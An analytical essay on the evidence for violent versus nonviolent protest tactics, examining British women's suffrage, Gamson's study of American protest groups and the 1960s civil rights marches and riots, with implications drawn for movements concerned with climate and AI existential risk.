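# Violent and Nonviolent Tactics in Twentieth-Century Movements, and What They Imply for Reducing Existential Risk

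## The question and how effectiveness is measured

Social movements press governments and companies for change through tactics such as petitions, marches, strikes, blockades, sabotage and, occasionally, killing. Scholars of protest have long disagreed about which of these work. The question now also interests people who want to reduce existential risk, which the EA Forum's *Existential risk* page defines as a risk that threatens to destroy the long-term potential of life. Human extinction would qualify, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. People who fear such an outcome from climate change or advanced artificial intelligence often look to history for guidance on tactics, but they draw opposite conclusions.

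### Gaensbauer's claim

Evan Gaensbauer stated one of these lessons in 2023 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Gaensbauer, who had organised effective altruist groups for about a decade, wrote that most of the evidence favours nonviolence, and that nonviolent methods had been far more effective than violent ones in the twentieth-century movements that even remotely resemble efforts against existential risk.

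*Some Takes on Radical Action and Existential Risk Reduction*, a short piece by Gaensbauer, gives the history behind the claim, dividing environmentalism into three waves. The first ran through the late 1960s and the 1970s. According to Gaensbauer, it grew more radical, and in places violent, as the 1970s went on. As a result, it lost public support and provoked an overwhelming response from the state, which ended it. The second wave, in the 1980s, was more moderate and included the anti-nuclear movement and the campaign to protect the ozone layer. The third is the resurgence of recent years.

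In *Some Takes*, Gaensbauer likens the third wave to the first because it has grown more radical over time. In the 2023 exchange, Gaensbauer instead likened it to the second because violence has stayed rare among tens of millions of participants and the public is more supportive. Both comparisons could be true if "radical" means disruptive rather than violent, but then the argument depends on distinguishing disruption from violence.

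As examples of violence, Gaensbauer linked to an encyclopedia's list of ecoterrorist acts and to the 1982 bombing of a Toronto plant where Litton Industries made parts for cruise missiles. Gaensbauer's example of radical nonviolence was Plowshares, a religious anti-war movement whose members have damaged weapons and military equipment since 1980.

Three waves are thin support for the "strong negative correlation" Gaensbauer described between violence and success, since they give only three data points and nobody had counted either the violence or the successes. The dates also fit the claim poorly. According to the magazine Prospect, environmental arson and sabotage in the United States fell sharply only after 2003, once the authorities had jailed dozens of activists. Much American sabotage therefore happened between the second and third waves, and policing seems to have done much to end it.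 The third wave fits the claim better. Roger Pielke, in the newsletter *The Honest Broker*, cites an academic analysis in which environmental terrorism peaked several decades ago and generally declined through 2019, though the data end just as the third wave was building.

The Forum's readers mostly objected to how the post presented violence. One called violence both immoral and ineffective, and complained that the post, taken alone, read as though violent approaches were worth considering. The timing made this worse, because *Time* had just published an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that set off a public argument about violence and AI. Another reader thought the list of violent acts should have come after the argument against them. Gaensbauer added a disclaimer and replied that the aim was to describe what had worked, not to pass moral judgement. Gaensbauer also expressed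 abhorrence of terrorism and rejected it even if someone could show that it achieved its goals. This reply separates whether violence works from whether it is right. The critics had combined these questions, but answering the first does not settle the second.

Gaensbauer presented the post as a reference for later ones that would make the full empirical case. Those later posts do not seem to have appeared. In March 2026 Gaensbauer's Forum profile listed three series of posts, on effective altruism as a paradigm, on religion and on wild animal welfare. The Forum's index page *Social and intellectual movements* doesn't list a sequel either, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits the original post. The index does list other people's work on the subject, including Charlie Harrison's 2023 posts on what protests against genetically modified crops might teach campaigners for a pause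 in AI, and Michael Dickens's 2025 review of whether protests work.

### Which movements are comparable

Estimating a new case's chances from old ones requires a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. Campaigns against nuclear weapons come closest to existential-risk reduction, because they tried to avert a catastrophe that had not yet happened and the danger came from a technology that rival states each had reasons to keep. Environmental movements are also close, since they oppose profitable industries over harms that cross borders, and many of the people they hope to protect are not yet born.

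Suffragists and civil rights marchers, by contrast, were protesting an injustice that was already under way. The people who suffered it did much of the protesting, and a change in the law was a large part of what they wanted. They belong in the comparison only as reform movements, which seek a change of law, policy or industry practice under the existing government. Even so, they are closer to the climate and AI movements than maximalist campaigns are, which aim to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Most of the best-known worldwide figures on nonviolent success come from maximalist campaigns. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, had reviewed the research on protests and warned that it may not generalise to uprisings. Likewise, findings about uprisings may not generalise to protests for reform.

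### The ladder of tactics

Tactics fall roughly into four levels, though many studies use fewer and differ over where violence begins. The review *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) classifies protest by whether it breaks the society's norms for expressing disagreement and whether it directly harms people or property.

| Rung | Typical acts | Category in Shuman and colleagues |
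| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful protest | Petitions, rallies, peaceful marches | Normative nonviolent |
| Disruptive nonviolent action | Sit-ins, road blockades | Nonnormative nonviolent |
| Property destruction | Deliberate damage to things and not to people | Violent |
| Violence against people | Acts meant to injure or kill, or that recklessly risk it | Violent |

Most of the disagreement is over the third rung, property damage. Plowshares activists damage weapons but do not attack people. Gaensbauer calls them nonviolent, as would anyone who reserves the word "violence" for harm to people. The definition that Shuman and colleagues use counts the same acts as violent. The FBI's definition of ecoterrorism also included violence against property, as Prospect notes, and shortly after September 11, 2001, the FBI named ecoterrorism the leading domestic terror threat.

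Activists also disagree about what counts as nonviolent. Peoples' Global Action, an international network of anti-globalisation groups, dropped the word "non-violent" from its call for civil disobedience in the early 2000s. It explained that in India the word meant respect for life, while in the West it also meant respect for private property.

Moving the line between violent and nonviolent tactics can change a result a good deal. Suppose there were ten campaigns. Four stayed peaceful, and two of those won. Three destroyed property, and two of those won. Three attacked people, and none won. If property destruction counts as violence, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 50% of the time (two of four) and violent ones 33% (two of six). If it doesn't, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 57% of the time (four of seven) and violent ones never did (none of three). The gap grows from 17 to 57 percentage points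 with the same campaigns and outcomes. For this reason, the following sections always list property destruction separately.

### Four meanings of success

"Effective" is as slippery as "violent". A movement can succeed in at least four senses:

- **Public opinion.** More people agree with the cause, or are willing to join it.
- **Agenda.** Newspapers, parties and officials pay attention to the issue, whether or not they agree.
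- **Policy.** A government passes or enforces a law, or a company changes what it does.
- **Reduction of the danger.** The harm that the movement fears becomes less likely or less severe.

A tactic can do well on one of these and badly on another. A blockade that most people dislike may still draw wide press coverage to its subject. The historian Howard Zinn made a similar distinction in 1968, when he wrote that peaceful methods had been enough to raise civil rights as an issue but not to resolve it. Policy can also change without much effect on the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about climate activism and sabotage, describes cancelled pipelines and new solar subsidies as minor speed bumps, since greenhouse gas emissions continue to rise. For anyone concerned about catastrophe, the fourth sense matters most in the end, but it is also the hardest to measure, because nobody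 can observe how likely a nuclear war was in 1983 or how much a march changed the odds.

Shuman and colleagues think that confusion over outcomes explains much of the disagreement among researchers. In the studies they reviewed, lawful and peaceful protest tended to be best at mobilising people who already sympathised. Experiments in the United States and Iran, for example, found that nonviolent protests won more support than violent ones. More disruptive protest, and sometimes violent protest, seemed better at moving resistant audiences towards a change of policy. If so, a researcher who surveys sympathisers and one who tracks concessions could study the same movement and reach opposite conclusions.

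This pattern calls for caution because it comes from a narrative review, in which the reviewers decide how to weigh the studies. They themselves call it first evidence. Their "policy change" category also combines opinion polls about a policy with actual legislation, so a result in that category may mean only that a tactic made conservatives somewhat more favourable to a bill, not that the bill passed.

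Gaensbauer also moves between these senses of effectiveness. The evidence about the 1970s concerns public support and state repression, but the conclusion is about how well movements prevent global ecological catastrophe. Support and repression may bear on prevention, but that link needs its own evidence.

### Selection effects

Even with tactics and outcomes defined, a simple count of winners can mislead, partly because movements choose tactics according to their prospects. In a hypothetical set of twenty towns, residents want to close a polluting factory. In ten of them the council is sympathetic, so the residents send petitions, and eight factories close. In the other ten the council has refused for years, so frustrated residents break the factory's windows, and two factories close. Petitions appear to work four times as often as broken windows, but the councils might have made the same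 decisions whatever the residents did. The bias can also favor vandalism, if residents break windows only when they sense that a council is about to give way.

The other selection effect comes from records that miss failed peaceful campaigns. Suppose thirty of a hundred peaceful campaigns succeed, and so do thirty of a hundred violent ones. Newspapers report every violent campaign, but fifty of the peaceful failures end before any reporter notices. A historian using these reports would find thirty peaceful successes and only twenty peaceful failures. The historian would then calculate a success rate of 60% for peaceful campaigns and 30% for violent ones, although the true rate is 30% for both.

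JamesÖz (2025), in *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, observes that campaigners also tend to cite whichever past movement fits the strategy they already prefer. Those who favor disruption cite the Freedom Riders, who challenged segregation on interstate buses, those who favor technology cite the contraceptive pill, and those who favor deliberation cite the citizens' assembly that preceded Ireland's vote to lift its abortion ban. Few mention the times their strategy failed, such as democracy protests that ended in more authoritarian rule. JamesÖz, who works at the protest research group Social Change Lab, recommends deciding which cases are relevant before looking at their outcomes.

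A reader replied that this was too humble, because successful movements won for reasons that people can study. JamesÖz partly agreed but gave luck and timing a larger role. The founders of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, had run very similar campaigns a year before its launch without much success, so anyone judging the approach by that first attempt would have dismissed it.

### Radical flanks

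Most large movements mix tactics, which makes it hard to say what any one tactic achieved. A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. Suppose a residents' association asks a city to phase out a pesticide over ten years, while a smaller group demands an immediate ban and wrecks spraying equipment. The flank may help the association by making its plan look reasonable, so that the city hurries to sign it. Or voters may blame the association for the damage, and the city may cancel talks with it. The smaller group might become less popular in both cases, so a poll about that group alone could not show whether it had helped or hurt the association.

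Arguments about real movements often assume either that destructive tactics helped or that they hurt. *You Can't Trust Violence*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that a small number of destructive acts led to the word "ecoterrorist" and made a mostly peaceful movement look more extreme than it was. Andreas Malm, a Swedish writer who favours climate sabotage, credits property destruction with helping to win British women the vote. *Sabotage is the wrong climate radicalism* objects that Malm treats violence as essential whenever a successful campaign used both violent and nonviolent methods, and that other writers think the suffragettes' cause won in spite of the damage. The victory is consistent with either reading, and choosing between them requires knowing how the moderates would have fared alone.

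### Natural experiments

A natural experiment, in which an accident such as the weather decides who is exposed to a protest, can sometimes provide that missing comparison. In a hypothetical example, a union plans marches in forty similar towns on the same Saturday, but heavy rain falls on twenty of them and few people turn out there. A month later the towns vote on a minimum wage, which gets 53% of the vote in the dry towns and 50% in the wet ones. Rain on one Saturday has nothing to do with a town's politics, so the marches probably caused most of the three-point difference, provided the rain did not affect the vote in some other way.

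This avoids the problem with the factory towns, because the organisers did not choose where the marches would fail. But it only compares large marches with small ones, so it cannot show whether a blockade would have gained the union four points or lost it five. It also measures success by a vote on wages a month later, and a reduction in the chance of nuclear war cannot be counted the way votes can.

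## Women's suffrage and the first count of American protest groups

The British campaign for women's suffrage comes close to a side-by-side comparison of tactics. Two organisations made the same demand of the same governments in the same years, one within the law and the other increasingly outside it. The comparison is imperfect because each organisation affected the other's chances, and because the First World War broke out before either had won.

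### Suffragists and suffragettes

The suffragists of the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), led by Millicent Garrett Fawcett, petitioned, lobbied and marched. The suffragettes belonged to the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), which Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel founded in Manchester in 1903. In *How the battle for female suffrage in Britain was won* (Adams, Bush and colleagues), a discussion among four historians, June Purvis says the NUWSS had about 50,000 members before the war and the WSPU had 5,000 or fewer. Susan Pedersen writes in the London Review of Books that by 1914 the NUWSS had six hundred branches and the WSPU had eighty.

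For several years "militancy" mostly meant disruptive nonviolent action. In Riddell and Cowman's *Suffrage 100* (2018), a debate at the National Archives, Krista Cowman dates the first militant act to February 1904, when Christabel Pankhurst tried to amend a resolution at a meeting where Winston Churchill had spoken. Suffragettes went on to heckle ministers, try to rush Parliament and, from 1909, go on hunger strike in prison. The government responded by force-feeding hunger strikers.

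The early tactics brought in attention and money. *An Army Without Discipline?* (Bearman, 2007) reports that the WSPU's income nearly tripled in 1908–9, to £21,214, and reached £33,027 the year after. The moderate suffragists gained too. Their leader, Fawcett, wrote to *The Times* in 1906 that the militants had done more in twelve months to make the vote a matter of practical politics than her own side had done in twelve years. In early 1907 the NUWSS held its own procession through London. This looks like a positive radical flank effect, but the militants' tactics in 1906 were mainly shouting.

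Stone-throwing began in 1908 and became common in 1909. Many historians treat it as a rank-and-file response to repression. Bearman examined more than thirty demonstrations from 1909 and argues that WSPU leaders planned the escalation, that paid staff and other regular activists led it, and that it backfired by angering the public and helping the government justify force-feeding. The dispute affects how far the case can be generalised, because selection effects are weaker if leaders chose violence freely than if repression drove members to it.

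Arson and bombing began in 1912 and became routine in 1913. *Inflamed passions* (The Country Seat, 2021) explains that Bearman counted 337 attacks from claims the WSPU printed in its own newspaper. It lists 31 attacks on country houses, less than a tenth of that total. Fern Riddell counts 52 attacks in May 1913 alone. Bearman put the damage at about £700,000, or roughly £70 million in today's money, excluding slashed paintings and broken windows.

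The suffragette campaign killed at least four people, one of them a suffragette, and injured at least 24. The injured included postal workers in Dundee, who were burned in February 1913 in an attack aimed at the prime minister, H. H. Asquith. These casualties contradict both the WSPU leaders' statements that they would attack property and never human life and Purvis's claim that the suffragettes harmed nobody. Most of the campaign was property destruction, but some of it recklessly risked lives, so the campaign also included violence against people.

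### The votes in Parliament

Parliament voted on women's suffrage repeatedly, and the votes roughly show how MPs' support changed as the tactics did. The votes of 1910 to 1912 were on the Conciliation Bills, an all-party compromise that would have enfranchised about a million women. The 1910 figures come from the Bodleian Libraries (2010), the 1911 margin from the NUWSS newspaper *The Common Cause* (1912), and the wartime votes from Bell's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2017).

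| Vote | For | Against | Suffragette tactics at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons, July 1910 | 299 | 189 | Truce |
| Commons, May 1911 | 255 | 88 | Truce |
| Commons, March 1912 | 208 | 222 | Mass window-breaking that month |
| Commons, May 1913 | 219 | 266 | Arson and bombing |
| Commons, June 1917 | 385 | 55 | Suspended since August 1914 |
| Lords, January 1918 | 134 | 71 | Suspended since August 1914 |

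The cause won when, and only when, the suffragettes were quiet, which fits the view that militancy delayed the vote. Some supporters held this view at the time. In the March 1912 *Debate on the ‘Conciliation’ Bill, to enfranchise about 1 million Women voters*, the bill's proposer complained that the militants had "dimmed and darkened" its prospects.

But the 1912 defeat has another explanation. The Spectator (1912) reported that 47 Irish Nationalists voted against the bill and none for it. They wanted the parliamentary time for Irish Home Rule, and they feared that a fight over suffrage would break up the cabinet that was going to deliver it. A cable in *Women's Franchise*, from New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, puts the number at 41. On either count, the bill would have passed if they had abstained. Yet the bill had 134 more opponents than in 1911. At least 87 of the additional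 opponents were not Irish Nationalists, and the broken windows may have turned some of them against it. Eight MPs changing sides would have reversed the result, so either cause could have been decisive.

A win in 1912 probably would not have produced a law either. The bills of 1910 and 1911 passed this stage easily but went no further, because Asquith's government would not give them time. Asquith opposed women's suffrage, and many Liberals expected propertied women to vote Conservative. According to UK Parliament's *Militancy and Conciliation 1900-1912*, some in Parliament blamed militancy for the lack of progress, but many held the government equally responsible. The historian Robert Tombs blames a combination of the hostile reaction to violence, the Irish, and Liberal self-interest. Militancy could easily have lost the movement votes in the Commons without changing whether women got the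 franchise, which the government was withholding anyway.

The signs are clearer outside Parliament. Pedersen writes that all the evidence shows the later attacks were deeply unpopular, and that WSPU membership shrank while the NUWSS kept growing. But this does not settle whether the militants hurt the moderates. The violence may have helped the NUWSS recruit women who were repelled by arson and wanted a respectable alternative, while hardening MPs against women's suffrage.

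### Why the vote came in 1918

When war broke out in August 1914, the WSPU stopped its attacks and backed the war effort, while other societies went on campaigning peacefully. Men who had been away on service no longer met the residency rules for voting, so the next election needed a new register, and an all-party conference met to design one. By January 1917, when the conference took up women's suffrage, several opponents had left and the Speaker of the Commons had replaced them with supporters, according to UK Parliament. The members agreed by 15 votes to 6 that some women should vote, but rejected equal terms with men by 12 to 10. The formula they recommended passed by 9 to 8. The resulting Act, of February 1918, gave the vote to 8.4 million women, all over thirty and subject to a property qualification. Women gained the vote on equal terms with men in 1928.

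Historians who credit militancy for this mostly argue that ministers feared its return. Purvis and Riddell both take this view, and Riddell adds that a government trying to restore order after the war, with Russia in revolution, had special reason to want calm. The motive is plausible, but neither historian quotes a minister who admitted to it, and Riddell presents it partly as a personal belief. The argument also requires that a government that had refused to yield while buildings were burning later yielded to the mere possibility of more fires. *Did militancy help or hinder the granting of women's suffrage in Britain?* (Purvis, 2019) makes the broader claim that militancy was central to winning the vote, but it counts legal as well as illegal acts as militancy. This claim is easier to defend, but it gives little support to Andreas Malm's argument for property destruction.

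Julia Bush, another of the four historians in the discussion, argues that militancy and the war together delayed legislation at first, since no government could be seen to give in to arson. She thinks the suffragettes' own tactics had left them with no way to make progress, and that the war got them out of that position. Jad Adams partly disagrees. He argues that the violence disgusted people but kept votes for women on the agenda when Ireland, strikes and the German threat might have crowded it out.

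Others credit the war. UK Parliament's *What Difference Did the War Make?* points out that many of the women who did war work were too young or too poor to benefit from the Act, so the popular claim that women earned the vote through that work fits the Act badly. Adams argues more plausibly that wars and revolutions force nations to rethink who belongs to them. At least seven other countries enfranchised women in 1918, which British window-breaking can hardly explain.

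Teele (2015), in *Militancy shines on the big screen, but democratic tactics actually won British women the vote*, doubts that the war changed many minds. American women after the Civil War, British women after the Boer War and French women after the First World War all appealed to their wartime service without winning the vote, while women in several neutral countries won it. Teele's archival research points to a pact that the NUWSS made with the Labour Party in 1912. The NUWSS gave Labour money and campaign workers to fight Liberal candidates, and Labour put women's suffrage in its programme. This looked like a poor bargain while Labour had only about forty MPs. Then the war brought a coalition government, and Arthur Henderson, who had helped design the pact, joined the cabinet. He lobbied to include women in the reform and threatened to resign if they were left out.

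Teele's account has the best evidence of the four, because it shows that Henderson had power and a reason to act, and that he did act. The explanation still depends on the war, which produced both the coalition and the need for a new register, and we can't know from it what Henderson would have done without the pact. But it explains how a peaceful organisation with no prospects in 1914 could be well placed in 1917. The early disruption probably helped too, by making the cause popular. The case for the arson is the weakest, because it won no law while it lasted and the argument for its later influence rests on a fear that nobody has documented well. However, the margin at the conference was one vote, so even a slight fear might have mattered.

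*Militantism and Non-Violence in the Women's Suffrage Movement* (Rueda, 2025) describes a project to map the meetings of both organisations from 1910 to 1914 and trace their effect on newspaper coverage. This would be the first quantitative comparison of the two, but the project had no results as of December 2025. *Activism and the Electoral Participation of Women* (Morgan-Collins and Rueda, 2025) found that more women registered to vote in places near the route of the Pilgrimage, a national march that the suffragists held in 1913. The march seems to have drawn women into politics, though the study did not compare it with militant action.

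### Gamson's 53 groups

The outcome in a single country is consistent with all these readings. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson made the first systematic count of what happened to protest groups. He compiled a long list of organisations from histories of American movements between 1800 and 1945 and drew names from it at random. To qualify, a group had to be mobilising people who were not yet organised, against an opponent outside their own ranks. Of the 64 that qualified, 53 had left enough evidence to study. They ranged from the League of American Wheelmen, cyclists who wanted better roads, to the pro-Nazi German American Bund.

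Gamson sampled groups at random, so he could not pick them to suit a theory. His sample still left out groups that historians had never mentioned, which were probably small and unsuccessful.

Gamson measured success in two ways. *Acceptance* meant that the group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of its constituency, for example by negotiating with it. *New advantages* meant that the people it spoke for got at least some of what it demanded, either during the campaign or within fifteen years of its end. Goldstone (2004) observes that Gamson was willing to call a movement successful in one sense even if it achieved none of its policy goals. Twenty groups won both, five gained only acceptance, six gained only new advantages, and 22 won neither.

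Fifteen of the groups were involved in violence, which Gamson defined as deliberate injury to people or property. Eight used violence, whether or not they started it. The other seven were attacked by police, mobs or employers and did not fight back.

| Relation to violence | Groups | Won new advantages | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used violence | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| No violence on either side | 38 | 20 | 53% |
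| Targets of violence only | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The result surprised many readers, because scholars had commonly assumed that desperate groups turned to violence and that it led to failure. Gamson attributed both the violence and the success to the groups' growing strength, and did not conclude that violence worked. The groups that used it relied mainly on other methods, such as strikes, and added violence when they were already gaining ground and their victims were unpopular enough to make it fairly safe. Weakness likewise explains the bottom row, since authorities and mobs attack groups they expect to crush. The factory towns in the previous section presented the same problem, except that here the bias makes violence look more effective.

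### The reanalyses

Gamson published the data with the book, and other sociologists soon reworked them. Jack Goldstone made the most radical criticism in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980). Sixteen of the 53 groups had wanted to displace their opponents, and only one of them won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. Goldstone argued that once one allowed for this difference in aims, neither organisation nor tactics affected whether groups achieved their goals. In his view, groups succeeded when a national crisis, such as a war or a depression, shook the political system. British women's suffrage would fit this explanation rather well.

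Gamson replied in the same journal that year. He disputed how Goldstone had reclassified particular groups and their successes, and defended the view that challengers can improve their chances by how they organise and act. Much of the disagreement was over how to code individual cases, which can change the result in a sample this small.

Other reanalyses agreed with Goldstone about aims but gave more weight to what groups did. Homer Steedly and John Foley, in *The Success of Protest Groups* (1979), found that the groups most likely to succeed did not seek to displace their opponents, had allies and avoided internal splits. Willingness to use sanctions, which include strikes and boycotts as well as violence, also helped, but less. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalyzed the data in 1992 with newer statistical methods and again found that seeking to displace opponents and splitting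 into factions hurt a group most.

The gap in success rates between the violent and peaceful groups is too small to support a strong conclusion. If violence made no difference, the eight violent groups would be like a random draw from the 46 groups in the top two rows of the table, and six or more of them would succeed about 22% of the time. If two of the six successful violent groups had failed, the violent groups' success rate would have been 50%, just below that of the peaceful groups.

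The failure of all seven targets is harder to attribute to luck. Seven groups picked at random from the 53 would have less than a one in a hundred chance of including no winners. But this category reflects what opponents did to a group. Counting these seven as violent groups would also reverse the headline result, because 6 of the 15 groups caught up in violence succeeded, or 40%, against 53% of the rest.

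Eight cases are also too few to show which kind of violence mattered. Gamson's definition covered both property damage, such as wrecking a barn, and attacks on people, such as beating a strikebreaker. Splitting the eight groups by type would leave only a handful in each. Later worldwide datasets have far more cases, but these are mostly maximalist campaigns, and Gamson's data suggest that groups trying to displace their opponents have very different prospects from those seeking reform.

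## Civil rights marches and urban riots in the 1960s

The American civil rights movement provides much more evidence than Gamson's 53 groups. Within one decade black Americans protested both peacefully and violently on a large scale, while pollsters, newspapers and county election offices recorded how the rest of the country responded. In the best-known comparison of the two kinds of protest, *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow concludes that peaceful protest helped the movement and that riots probably caused the Democrats to lose the 1968 presidential election. Researchers who looked at donations, budgets and local votes have found that militancy, and sometimes rioting, also brought gains.

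### From the sit-ins to the riots

The movement's mass phase began with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and grew quickly after February 1960, when black students sat down at whites-only lunch counters across the South and refused to leave. John F. Kennedy campaigned on civil rights that year but made clear once in office that he would propose no legislation. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), by NCRP, a watchdog for American foundations, argues that only a mass movement could have changed Kennedy's mind and broken the Senate's resistance.

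In the spring of 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963. Kennedy sent Congress a bill that June, and the Civil Rights Act became law in July 1964. On 7 March 1965, state troopers beat marchers in Selma, Alabama, and the Voting Rights Act followed in August.

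Riots broke out in Harlem two weeks after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 became law, and in the Watts district of Los Angeles five days after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 did. There were riots in Newark and Detroit in 1967, and in more than a hundred cities in April 1968 after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rioters mostly destroyed property, but dozens of people died in the worst riots, many of them shot by police or soldiers.

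These riots came too late to have caused the laws of 1964 and 1965, but fear of violence may have contributed to them. Black residents of Birmingham rioted in May 1963, after bombings aimed at King and his brother, and the Kennedy administration worried that other cities would follow.

### Comparing counties

Wasow began by asking whether white Americans voted differently when a protest had taken place nearby. A county counted as exposed if it lay within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election. The protest had to involve at least ten participants or, in one of the two datasets, at least ten arrests. A hundred miles is roughly the area in which local media might cover an event. Wasow then estimated an equation for the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, which in simplified form is:

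D(i, t) = β × P(i, t) + γ × D(i, t−1) + controls + α(i) + error

D(i, t) is the Democratic share of the vote in county i at election t, and P(i, t) is 1 if the county was exposed and 0 otherwise. The term α(i) accounts for everything about a county that stayed the same, such as its region, while the controls cover things that changed, such as income and unemployment. The coefficient of interest, β, is the change in the Democratic vote associated with exposure. Wasow used the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for black Americans' interests, and ran many of the tests only on counties that were at least 90% white, where the county's vote is close to the white vote.

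Wasow found that exposure to nonviolent protest was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the Democratic vote share, and exposure to violent protest with a fall of 2.2 to 5.4 points. Both results held when he compared only counties with similar populations.

One dataset counts a protest as violent if at least 30 people took part and it caused detectable injury or property damage, so the results cannot separate the effects of property destruction from those of violence against people. The nonviolent category likewise combines lawful marches with illegal sit-ins. Protests may also have been more common in places where opinion was already changing, which would produce the same pattern even if the protests had no effect.

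### The role of the press

Few white voters saw a protest in person, so any effect on them probably came through the news. Movement leaders therefore often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening broadcast, and they chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to react brutally. Peaceful protests that met no violence attracted less interest. One reporter in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, found that even an unprecedented picket line made "a dull story".

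Wasow collected about 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers and found that one day's protests helped predict the next day's headlines, beyond what earlier headlines already predicted. Nonviolent protests predicted headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, while violent protests predicted headlines and speeches about riots. Congress also influenced coverage, since its debates predicted headlines too.

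Wasow also compared 3,213 articles about 500 protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent events, and "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of violent ones. Neutral words such as "store" also appeared in different contexts. Among articles that mentioned a store, 46% of those about nonviolent protests described a boycott or sit-in there, while 77% of those about violent protests also mentioned a riot. Protests received more coverage when police used violence, but the framing depended mainly on what the protesters did.

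The roles were reversed in Albany, Georgia, in July 1962, when the police chief held his officers back and some protesters threw bricks and bottles. The *New York Times* reported this on its front page, and King called a day of penance.

Wasow argues that protests influenced votes through press coverage, but he had no county-level record of that coverage. He therefore could not check whether votes shifted most in the counties that saw the most hostile coverage. Violent protest also did not predict national polls on crime and disorder, though the polls were infrequent enough that the test could have missed a real link.

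### Rain in April 1968

To better isolate cause and effect, Wasow studied the week after King's death on 4 April 1968. His data include 137 violent protests that month, about 95% of them in that week. Rain fell in some counties and not others, so he could compare wet counties with dry ones as a natural experiment.

The calculation has two stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wet week cut a county's chance of being near a riot from 60% to 40%, and that wet counties voted one point more Democratic in November than dry ones. If rain affected the vote only through riots, the 20-point drop in exposure raised the Democratic vote share by one point. Going from no chance of exposure to certain exposure would therefore lower it by five points.

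Wasow estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic share in counties at least 90% white by 5.6 to 7.9 points. A simple comparison of that autumn's vote in exposed and unexposed counties gave a smaller fall, 1.6 to 1.8 points. As a check, Wasow repeated the rainfall test for the first days of April, before the assassination, and for 11 to 30 April, when the riots were mostly over. Rain in those periods had no detectable relationship with the November vote.

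In the 1968 presidential election, Richard Nixon, who campaigned on "law and order", beat the Democrat Hubert Humphrey by only about half a million votes, while the segregationist George Wallace carried much of the Deep South. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times, assuming that King had lived and the 137 violent protests had not happened, which gave Humphrey about two extra points in each county exposed to the protests. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio, and won with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed.

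### How far to trust the rainfall method

The method requires that rain that week affected the November vote only by preventing riots, but rain also keeps people away from vigils and memorial marches. Wasow's data list only 18 black-led nonviolent protests in the four weeks after the assassination and may omit many more, which the analysis cannot adjust for. The estimate understates the damage from riots if those gatherings won white sympathy, and overstates it if they alarmed white voters.

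Rainfall is also not independent across counties. A storm covers whole states, so a thousand counties may amount to only a few dozen independent observations. If the rain fell on regions that were drifting towards or away from the Democrats for other reasons, the method would attribute the drift to riots. The checks on other dates make this less likely, but they covered only two periods, whereas some other rainfall studies have tested hundreds of dates.

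The rainfall estimates are at least three times as large as those from the plain comparison, which is another reason for caution. Riots that rain could prevent may have done unusual political damage, the plain comparison may be biased, or the rainfall estimates may be too high. I am more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

The simulation also assumes that all of Humphrey's extra votes would have come from Nixon, although some white voters who left the Democrats chose Wallace. It applies an estimate for white voters to whole counties, including cities with many black voters. But two points is far below the rainfall estimates, and a larger figure would have made Humphrey's win more likely. The result supports the claim that the riots could have decided a close election, but the 75% is not a reliable probability.

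The rainfall test compares more rioting with less rioting just after King's assassination. It doesn't compare riots with marches, so the only evidence that nonviolent protest gained votes comes from the county comparisons, which are weaker.

### Donations to moderate groups

The reactions of outside supporters mattered as well as those of white voters. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Herbert Haines argues that the mainstream organisations benefited from the growth of black radicalism, the movement's more extreme wing or "radical flank". His financial evidence, first published in a 1984 article, covers the money seven organisations received from outside supporters such as foundations, churches, companies and the government.

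*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's book, lists the seven organizations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) were at the moderate end, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were at the radical end. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, CORE's and SNCC's income fell as they turned towards black nationalism. Haines concluded that donors who disliked the radicals gave to the moderates instead.

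In June 1963, weeks after the Birmingham protests, white businessmen and philanthropists joined civil rights leaders in a council that distributed donations and used its control of the money to discourage civil disobedience.

Morgan objects that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. The gaps are less damaging than that sounds, because the moderates' records, which matter most to the argument, were fairly complete. A bigger problem is that the moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed, and donors may simply have been backing a movement that was winning. Later increases also had other causes. Grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of the Ford Foundation's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's records. The riots may have contributed, but the foundation also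 had new leadership, and its staff were pressing for more support for racial justice.

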